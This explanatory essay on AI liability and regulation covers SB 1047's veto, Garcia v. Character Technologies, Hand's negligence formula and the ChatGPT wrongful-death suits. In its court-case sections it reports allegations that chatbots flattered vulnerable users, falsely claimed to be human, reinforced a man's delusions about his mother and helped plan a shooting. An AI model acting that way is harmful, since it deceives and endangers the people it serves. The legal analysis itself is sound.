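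A good counterargument, also from the article, is that regulators have controlled many risks anyway. New machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. Scientists understand the pollutants from burning fuel well, so a regulator can predict much of the damage from an engine without knowing how the engine works. Flying has become extremely safe even though nobody can calculate every way an airliner might fail. Engineers build in backups, and a limited number of competent organizations run the system and learn from small failures. According to the article, control is likely to be harder where the cause of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology has broad and poorly defined abilities.

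Companion chatbots are a hard case. Larkspur's engineers could not tell from the program's code how a lonely fifteen-year-old would respond to a chatbot friend available every evening. The largest AI models also have broad abilities, but as with nuclear plants, only a few companies can afford to build them, few enough for a government to supervise.

A company can also be unaware of a harm because it never tested for it, as Massengill was. Lawmakers can require companies to run tests without knowing what the tests will find. Such a requirement is probably the best answer to Collingridge, at least for harms that a test can detect before release.

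### Who pays for a rule and who benefits

Even when lawmakers know enough to act, the people for and against a rule are rarely equally organized. For example, a rule might require five chatbot companies to spend $10 million each on safety testing, and prevent a hundred serious injuries a year among ten million teenage users. If each injury would have cost a family $1 million, the rule would be worth having, because it would save $100 million and cost $50 million. But each company would have $10 million at stake and good reason to hire a lobbyist, while the average benefit would be $10 per user. Few parents would campaign for an afternoon over that. Ben's parents would have had far more to gain, but before he collapsed they didn't know he would be one of the hundred.

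Political scientists describe this as a problem of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a similar imbalance in technology itself, whose benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. An injury partly corrects the imbalance because the victims then know who they are and can find one another, hire lawyers and testify to a legislature.

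Diffuse groups sometimes win without waiting for a disaster. The women's organizations of the 1930s campaigned for the drug bill long before the elixir. Industries can also split. According to the article, advocates of control often lose the early fights but gain ground as a product spreads and its damage becomes harder to deny. Industry therefore doesn't always win, but people are hurt in the meantime.

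### Why companies wait too

A company can be careful before the law requires it, but care takes time and a competitor may not bother. Suppose Larkspur delays its chatbot for six months to study how teenagers use it. If a rival launches immediately, Ben and his friends may already have chosen the rival's chatbot by the time Larkspur's safer one appears. Both companies might prefer that everyone test, but neither wants to be the only one. A rule that binds them both removes that worry, so competition is also an argument for regulation. The argument is weaker when only one state regulates, because companies elsewhere may escape the rule and the state may fear that its own companies will leave.

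The fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful only if the company already takes the danger seriously. The best reason to expect companies to act first is that customers and courts punish dangerous products, so a careful company should eventually come out ahead. But Massengill didn't run a cheap safety test, even though it would have benefited enormously from one.

Prevention is also hard to see from inside a company. If Larkspur's safety team had stopped the chatbot from praising Ben's fasting, Ben would have gone to school as usual. The team could have shown its managers a delayed product and a bill for testing, but not the hospital stay it had prevented. A governor who signs a successful safety law has the same problem.

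Officials can make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked openly with local leaders and businesses to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did better in those counties in 2000 than their 1996 results elsewhere would suggest. They consider this only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways. A more reliable method, used in aviation, is to record minor failures that killed nobody and learn from them.

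### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) initially covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. The bill dealt only with what it called critical harm, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Critical harm also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

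Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Negligence law uses the same standard, but Ben's parents can sue only after Ben has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 would have applied before a developer began training. The developer would have needed a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. It would have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, and it could not have released the model if the risk remained unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would also have reported safety incidents to the state attorney general, which might have given California something like aviation's record of minor failures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes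 AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable for imminent threats to public safety as well as for actual harm.

SB 1047 passed the State Assembly by 41 votes to 9 (Fortune, 2024). Its supporters included several AI startups and two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio called it "a positive and reasonable step". Supporters feared that without its safeguards, a powerful model might help someone attack infrastructure or build a nuclear weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that most of the safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

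Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said that the bill would harm smaller developers, who were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Fortune reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Li. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. A LawAI legal commentary on an earlier version said that the safeguards would substantially reduce the risks but would also have costs.

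### Why Newsom vetoed it

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that California might well need to act alone. But Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. The bill also ignored where people used a model, so it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Newsom wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

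Lack of knowledge seems to explain the veto best. In the same message, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous thirty days, all on "specific, known risks". He was evidently willing to regulate AI companies when the harm was familiar, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

Industry pressure explains the veto almost as well. Newsom points out early in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warns about holding back innovation. Opponents who lose in both houses of a legislature can still block a bill by persuading the governor. Some of Newsom's stated reasons also don't seem decisive, since the next year he signed SB 53, a narrower law that again singled out developers of very large models. But nobody outside the governor's office knows how much the lobbying mattered. It probably mattered more because the harm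 was hypothetical, so no injured families were asking Newsom to sign.

The other explanations are weaker here. Newsom could expect little credit for preventing a catastrophe, but the same was true of the legislators who passed the bill. Competition might explain why no developer would take on all of these duties alone, but not why one would oppose a bill that would have put the same duties on its largest rivals.

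### The case that the veto was right

The cost of training a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have changed only with inflation. If training had become cheaper, a company could have built an equally dangerous model for $20 million, and the bill would not have covered it.

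The duty of care also covered many copies of a model that other people had modified. A company that let anyone download its model would have had to consider how strangers might change it, and might have decided not to share it. That may be how a bill about $100 million models could hurt small developers, who often build on models that larger companies give away. Nobody had much experience judging what counted as reasonable care against an AI catastrophe. A jury can compare Larkspur with other makers of children's products, but it would have had few useful comparisons for an AI developer. Dickinson's worry that early laws lock in a wrong guess is a fairly strong objection to a bill like this.

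These are serious objections, and they make the veto defensible. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker, because the bill required precautions only against critical harm. A model that can help design a weapon can do so in an ordinary chatbot, whatever most customers use it for. The point about small models is a reason to cover more of them, but it doesn't justify leaving large ones unregulated.

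The request for evidence is harder to judge. Tests can provide some evidence before anyone is hurt, and SB 1047 would have required developers to run them. But for some catastrophes, the most convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. A 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee warned that if AI abilities advanced suddenly, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

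## How a court decides whether a chatbot maker owes its users a duty of care

SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into a statute. Without a statute, a judge decides whether the duty exists, often before either side has produced any evidence. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, had to decide this in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of a 14-year-old. Her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), filed on May 21, decided only that most of the claims could go ahead.

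### What Megan Garcia alleged

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company. Because the defendants had moved to dismiss the case, Conway took the following facts from the complaint and assumed they were true.

Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son, downloaded the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it, wrote to the character one last time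 and died by suicide.

Until August 2024, the app was rated for children aged twelve and over. Its characters stammered, displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and often insisted they were real people when users asked. Some had labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist".

Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. They also argued that they owed Sewell no duty of care.

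### From a foreseeable risk to a duty

Florida law does not usually make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide. The exception is someone who takes custody or control of that person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of Sewell, but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway noted that Garcia had cited no authority for that argument.

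Conway found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about a worker whose trenching machine hit an underground electric cable, the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be able to control the risk. Garcia's complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers. They had released the app anyway, and they could control how it worked. On those facts, Conway ruled, they had a duty to reduce the risk or ensure that sufficient precautions were taken.

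Much of the alleged knowledge dated from the founders' time at Google, where they had worked on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", because people naturally assume that someone is behind words they can understand. The founders left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Garcia therefore did not need to point to an earlier death to show that the harm was foreseeable, because engineers had predicted roughly this kind of harm before the product existed.

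The foreseeability needed to create a duty is also fairly easy to show. *McCain* separates it from the foreseeability that matters to causation. To find a duty, a judge asks only whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of danger. The narrower question of whether the particular injury was foreseeable comes later and usually goes to the jury. In Ben's case, a judge would need to accept only that a chatbot friend might encourage some teenagers to hurt themselves. Larkspur could still argue at trial that nobody would have expected Ben to collapse.

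Conway addressed the duty question in a few paragraphs and did not explain how *McCain*'s general rule fits with Florida's narrower rule on suicide. The most plausible answer is that the narrower rule protects people who only failed to step in, whereas Garcia alleged that the defendants had created the danger. An appeals court might have wanted the ruling to make that argument, because a rule based only on foreseeable risk could cover almost anything people sell.

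### A product, but not its ideas

The legal text that Florida courts follow on strict liability does not define "product" and lists only tangible examples. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. One rejected a claim over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing, and another declined to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff argued that the app had distracted the driver, a claim that did not depend on the ideas the app conveyed. A federal magistrate judge later recommended a similar ruling about Grindr, a dating app that allegedly failed to detect underage users. The parties ended that case before the trial judge could adopt the recommendation.

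Conway sorted Garcia's complaints in the same way. Some concerned what the characters had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others were that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and was designed to give characters human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

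This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters write, but much harder to apply to their mannerisms. Having a character type "Uhm" is a design decision, but the "Uhm" is also part of what the character writes. Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a weak test on its own, since every conversation on an app is possible only because of the app's design.

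### Whether the output is speech

Conway accepted part of the defendants' First Amendment argument. The Constitution protects the right to receive speech as well as to produce it, and companies can sometimes assert their customers' rights. The Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not legally buy the beer. Character Technologies could likewise defend its users' right to read the characters' messages. Conway added in a footnote that the chatbot had no rights of its own because it is not a person.

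The company still had to show that the output was speech, and it relied mostly on comparisons with video games and social media. Conway said it had not explained how a chatbot resembled them. Video games have First Amendment protection because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and in Conway's view the defendants had not said why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do the same.

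Conway then drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that tool's decisions than a human editor's, and was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company could still argue the point later, with evidence.

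### The claims against Google, and the claim that failed

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let two theories against Google proceed, although Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. One theory treated Google as a component maker, which can be liable if it takes a substantial part in building its component into a product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the specialized chips Google supplied through its cloud service.

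The other theory was that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong, which takes more than carelessness to prove. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models, and Conway found that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Conway also distinguished a Supreme Court case about Twitter, which had given the terrorist group ISIS only the service it gave everyone. Google, by contrast, served sophisticated customers and had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. An ordinary seller of computing power would have a much better chance of defeating such a claim.

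Conway dismissed outright only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and all of Sewell's conversations took place through a screen. Even if the conduct was outrageous, the company had directed it at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present. The claims for failure to warn and deceptive trade practices survived, as did one for negligence per se, which treats the breach of a safety statute as carelessness. Later statutes, such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots, may give future plaintiffs clearer rules to rely on.

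### The objections to the ruling

A losing party in federal court must usually wait until the end of a case to appeal. A trial judge can allow an earlier appeal if the case depends on a legal question that judges could reasonably answer differently, and if an answer might shorten the litigation. Character Technologies asked Judge Conway for permission to appeal the speech ruling, and she refused. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

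The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, had supported the request. It argued that a chatbot's words still carry a message to a reader, and that developers make expressive choices when they build the system, as do users when they write to it. According to the Daily Journal, a defense lawyer in the case said, "The First Amendment bars such attempted regulation via tort law." The fear behind these arguments is that juries will decide what people may read. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* argued that creators should not have to worry about liability for what a tiny fraction of their audience does.

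Eric Goldman, the law professor who covered the two rulings on Meta's advertisements, has long made a different objection to suits over the "design" of online services. He thinks features are how a service publishes its material, so a complaint about a feature is often really a complaint about the material. Garcia's objection to the characters' human mannerisms is a good example, because she would have had no reason to object to how the characters wrote if nothing they wrote had hurt Sewell.

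Matthew Bergman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Bloomberg Law that the idea of a minor having a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" was repugnant to the First Amendment. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that calling something speech does not settle whether the Constitution protects it, and that some states make it a crime to tell another person to commit suicide.

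FIRE probably has the stronger argument about whether the output is speech. People read it for ideas, stories and advice, and their interest in those does not obviously depend on who or what wrote them. Barrett was also discussing software that removes other people's posts, which is rather different from software that writes. But even a complete victory on this point would not have ended the case, because some of the safety measures at issue do not regulate speech. An age check restricts who can use a product, but neither it nor a button for reporting problems dictates what anyone writes. Claims over the characters' words were always the most exposed to a free speech defense, and that dispute continues. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the same argument against a different company in the federal case about the Florida State University shooting.

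### How a jury would judge breach

If *Garcia* had gone to trial, the jury would also have had to decide whether the company breached its duty.

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge, the *Anna C*, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank. The attendant who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

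Suppose Larkspur has two million users. Each year, about five of them suffer a serious injury that the chatbot's replies helped cause, with an average loss of $5 million. An engineer proposes a crisis detector that would recognize a user in danger and make the chatbot drop its friendly role and offer a helpline. The detector would cost $3 million a year to run. It would also wrongly interrupt 20,000 users, at perhaps $50 each in annoyance and lost business, which adds $1 million. The burden, B, is therefore $4 million a year, or $2 per user.

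P is the amount by which the detector would lower the chance of injury, since no detector catches everything. If it would prevent two of the five injuries, it lowers each user's risk by two in two million, or one in a million, and one millionth of $5 million is $5. Larkspur would be careless under Hand's formula because it would save $2 per user by exposing each of them to $5 of expected harm.

But if the detector prevented only one injury every two years, it would save $2.5 million a year and cost $4 million, so a reasonable company could leave it out. The detector also has to be worth its extra cost over the next best precaution. Suppose a simple keyword filter costs $500,000 a year and prevents one injury a year. Moving from the filter to the detector costs another $3.5 million and prevents one more injury, which is worth doing if the average loss is $5 million. It is not worth doing if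 the average loss is $3 million, even though the detector would still save more than it costs compared with doing nothing.

Jurors rarely see this arithmetic. Judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a company that defended itself by pricing a child's injuries might well hurt its own case. The formula still helps show why certain evidence matters. Internal warnings raise the probability of harm (P) that a company should have recognized, while a safeguard's false alarms and lost usefulness raise its burden (B). The formula is hard to apply to chatbots because nobody has reliable figures for how many injuries a given safeguard would prevent. A company that never measured this can't safely plead ignorance, because courts judge it by what it should have known.

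### Safer designs and industry custom

In product liability cases, courts apply a similar test to the design itself. Courts in many states consider whether there was a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the product less dangerous without spoiling it. The plaintiff might show that Larkspur could have built the detector, that it would have worked in time and that the chatbot would still have been worth using.

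States differ on how much of this the plaintiff must prove. Florida's highest court decided in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that an alternative design is helpful evidence but not a requirement, and that a product can be defective because it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect. California also accepts the consumer test, but under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) a plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, which helps the plaintiff considerably when the company holds most of the data.

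Larkspur might answer that no other chatbot company had a crisis detector either. Hand rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have heard the weather reports in time to take shelter, but few tug owners supplied radios. Hand held the owners of the two tugs liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt precautions and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

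Custom still counts as evidence, and it can hurt a defendant. If two of Larkspur's rivals had installed detectors, a jury would have reason to think the detectors were affordable. Garcia could have used Google's 2021 decision similarly, since a large company with the same technology had judged it too risky to release. Companion chatbot makers may have no settled custom, because there are few of them and their products are new.

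### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Courthouse News, they brought seven claims, including negligence, product liability and failure to warn. They alleged that their son first used ChatGPT for help with homework, and that it came to validate his most self-destructive thoughts while "functioning exactly as designed".

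Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the family's allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. It also noted that on the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. The allegation is close to a textbook argument that a safer alternative design was available. If it is true, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that blocking was technically impossible. The company could still argue that blocking was unwise, because a self-harm filter that blocks too much may cut off a person who had nobody else to talk to, which is worse than the annoyance caused by an overly strict copyright filter.

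OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Booth's *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's own misuse of the chatbot. *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the company invoked Section 230.

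The hundred referrals could help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked. The family can reply that the system detected a boy in danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. A jury would need to read the full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal, to judge which account is fairer.

Adam's earlier troubles are relevant to causation but do not settle it. California courts ask whether a product was a substantial factor in the harm, and a harm can have several. Misuse is a complete defense only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser fault by the user can still reduce the damages. OpenAI would have trouble showing that a distressed teenager confiding in ChatGPT was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if the evidence showed that Adam had made a considerable effort to get around its safeguards.

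### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. According to Fortune (2025), their central claim was that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. The plaintiffs then asked for one judge to handle the seven cases together with *Raine*. Five people, aged 16 to 48, had died in these eight cases, according to the request as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

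In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the cases. There were twelve by then, now called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts the preparatory stages of similar suits before one judge, so that witnesses need not testify twelve times and judges do not contradict one another. Each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the plan. The Raines opposed it, probably because they had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy paused all the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a coordinating judge took over.

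The plaintiffs who sought coordination listed five features that, they allege, OpenAI designed to make users psychologically dependent:

- a memory that stored intimate details from earlier conversations
- human mannerisms that conveyed empathy
- excessive agreement with whatever the user felt
- a tendency to keep conversations going
- availability at any hour, so that the chatbot could replace other people

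Excessive agreement looks like the strongest of these, because a company can measure it and train a model to do less of it, and the alleged internal warnings were about it. Round-the-clock availability looks the weakest, since nearly all software has it and it may help a person in crisis at night. Memory could go either way. It may deepen a user's attachment, but a chatbot that doesn't retain earlier conversations is more likely to miss growing distress.

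A California court would approach duty somewhat differently from Conway. California law starts from the rule that everyone owes others reasonable care, which favors the families. To decide whether to make an exception, judges weigh the factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and how heavy the burden of a duty would be. OpenAI's best precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to send him to a psychiatrist. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. The families can answer that the pastors weren't selling a mass-market product, and that nobody accused them of designing their advice to keep the man coming back.

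One of the twelve cases also concerns the death of a woman who had not been using ChatGPT herself, which raises the separate question of whether a chatbot maker owes a duty of care to people who don't use its product.

The litigation has kept growing. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) counted about two dozen suits at the time of a July 24 hearing. Plaintiffs' lawyers at the hearing expected 50 or more, and the judge began planning a process that could last years. Four more suits followed in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The total was 33 on December 1, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

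On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. The court does not appear to have ruled on the duty of care or set a date for a first trial.

State governments may sooner get an answer to a different question, which is whether OpenAI falsely claimed that its products were safe. Eight attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, mainly over such claims. Florida had already sued, so nine state courts will consider much the same allegations, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

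The key ruling on the duty of care itself may come from the appeals court that Murphy's order named to review the San Francisco proceeding. A published decision from that court would bind every trial court in California.

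## Whether the duty extends to people who never used the product

Ben talked to Larkspur's chatbot every evening, so the company at least had dealings with him. Imagine another user, Carl, who tells the chatbot that his neighbor is poisoning his dog. The chatbot agrees that she sounds dangerous, and after several weeks of these conversations, Carl attacks her. The neighbor has never heard of Larkspur. If she sues, the company will say that Carl hurt her and that it owed no duty of care to a stranger.

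Companies often win by arguing that they owe no duty to people who never used the product. American courts don't usually hold anyone responsible for controlling another person or warning a likely victim, even when a warning would have been easy. California's highest court described the exceptions in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about a coach who sexually abused young athletes. A defendant can owe a duty because it has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, or because it helped create the danger. A judge who finds that either exception applies then weighs the *Rowland* factors and may still limit the duty.

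The best argument for Carl's neighbor is probably that Larkspur helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who could find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to reach him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver, who had nothing to do with the contest. The court upheld a verdict against the station because it had encouraged the race. It also rejected a free speech defense, although the station had only broadcast words.

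She could also sue under strict product liability, which has protected bystanders in California since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The court reasoned that a buyer can at least inspect a car or choose another one, while the person it hits can't.

A court can refuse to impose a duty even when a company helped create a foreseeable danger. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught Covid-19 from her husband, who had allegedly caught it at work. The California Supreme Court accepted that this was foreseeable, but held that employers have no duty to protect their workers' families from the virus, because the burden and the number of possible lawsuits would be too great. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users could make much the same argument.

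### Tarasoff and Internet Brands

If a company did nothing to encourage the violence, the victim has to argue that the company should have spoken up. Two California cases suggest how to make that argument.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could allegedly have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they found him rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

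In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sue. It held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

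There is a decent case for extending this duty to chatbots, since people confide in them and the company can read the conversation and close the account. However, a therapist has professional training and knows each patient, while no human reads most chatbot conversations. California has also kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a boy who had said he would kill some young child in his neighborhood, and he killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. That reasoning would be a serious problem for victims of a mass shooting if the shooter had not singled them out beforehand.

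*Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) was about Model Mayhem, a networking website for models. Two men used it to find women, lured them to fake auditions, then drugged and raped them. One victim alleged that the site's owner had known about the men for months. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 did not block her claim, since the company could have warned its members without removing or editing anything they had posted. The court did not decide whether the company owed her a warning.

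The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps people suing a chatbot maker for failing to warn, and federal trial judges in California have to follow it. But Internet Brands had allegedly learned about the rapists from an outside source, not by reading what people wrote on its site. Doe was also a member, so the company had a way to reach her, while Carl's neighbor isn't on any list that Larkspur keeps.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

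Suzanne Adams, 83, was the woman in the San Francisco cases who had not been using ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on August 5, 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports the allegation that he had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o and that it reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, and Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide.

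OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because the state case was so similar. Federal courts can defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances under the *Colorado River* doctrine. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, finding that the state case might not settle the federal one. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to either of the people who died.

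Seeborg's reasons are still relevant to duty. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that a failure to warn depends on what the company knew, and that Soelberg's danger to himself "may not be the same risk" as his danger to his mother. OpenAI might have had plenty of evidence that its chatbot could worsen suicidal thoughts, but much less that it could make someone homicidal. So Soelberg's estate could win even if his mother's estate loses.

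Even so, of the third parties, Adams's estate seems to have the best argument that OpenAI helped create the danger. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT told a delusional man that his mother was targeting him, which is closer to the radio contest than to a therapist's failure to warn. The claims also concern the chatbot's design, so the estate doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI read the conversations.

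### The Florida State University shooting

The gunman at Florida State University killed two people and seriously injured five others in April 2025. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a food service executive visiting the campus. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, and a survivor sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has sued OpenAI separately, and a federal judge returned that case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

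Joshi's complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare, including in the parking garage shortly before he opened fire. It separately alleges that OpenAI failed to build a product that would alert a human to a specific plan for violence. Joshi says the conversations as a whole would have led "any thinking human" to see what was coming.

In a September 2026 motion reported by Law360, OpenAI denied that it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

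Whether OpenAI could have known depends on how a court treats information that only ChatGPT had processed. Joshi can argue that a reasonable company would have built a system to detect the pattern in the messages and alert a person. That argument doesn't require her to show that software "knows" anything. OpenAI can reply that each question might have come from a hunter or a novelist, and that the pattern is obvious only in hindsight.

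Florida law favors Joshi on the accusation that ChatGPT helped. Under *McCain*, which Judge Conway relied on in *Garcia*, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty to reduce it. The accusation that OpenAI failed to warn anyone looks weaker. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*, partly because even psychiatrists are bad at predicting violence. OpenAI will argue that it should not owe a warning if a psychiatrist who had met the patient did not.

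### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had much more warning before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Michigan Public (2026) reported around two dozen people injured.

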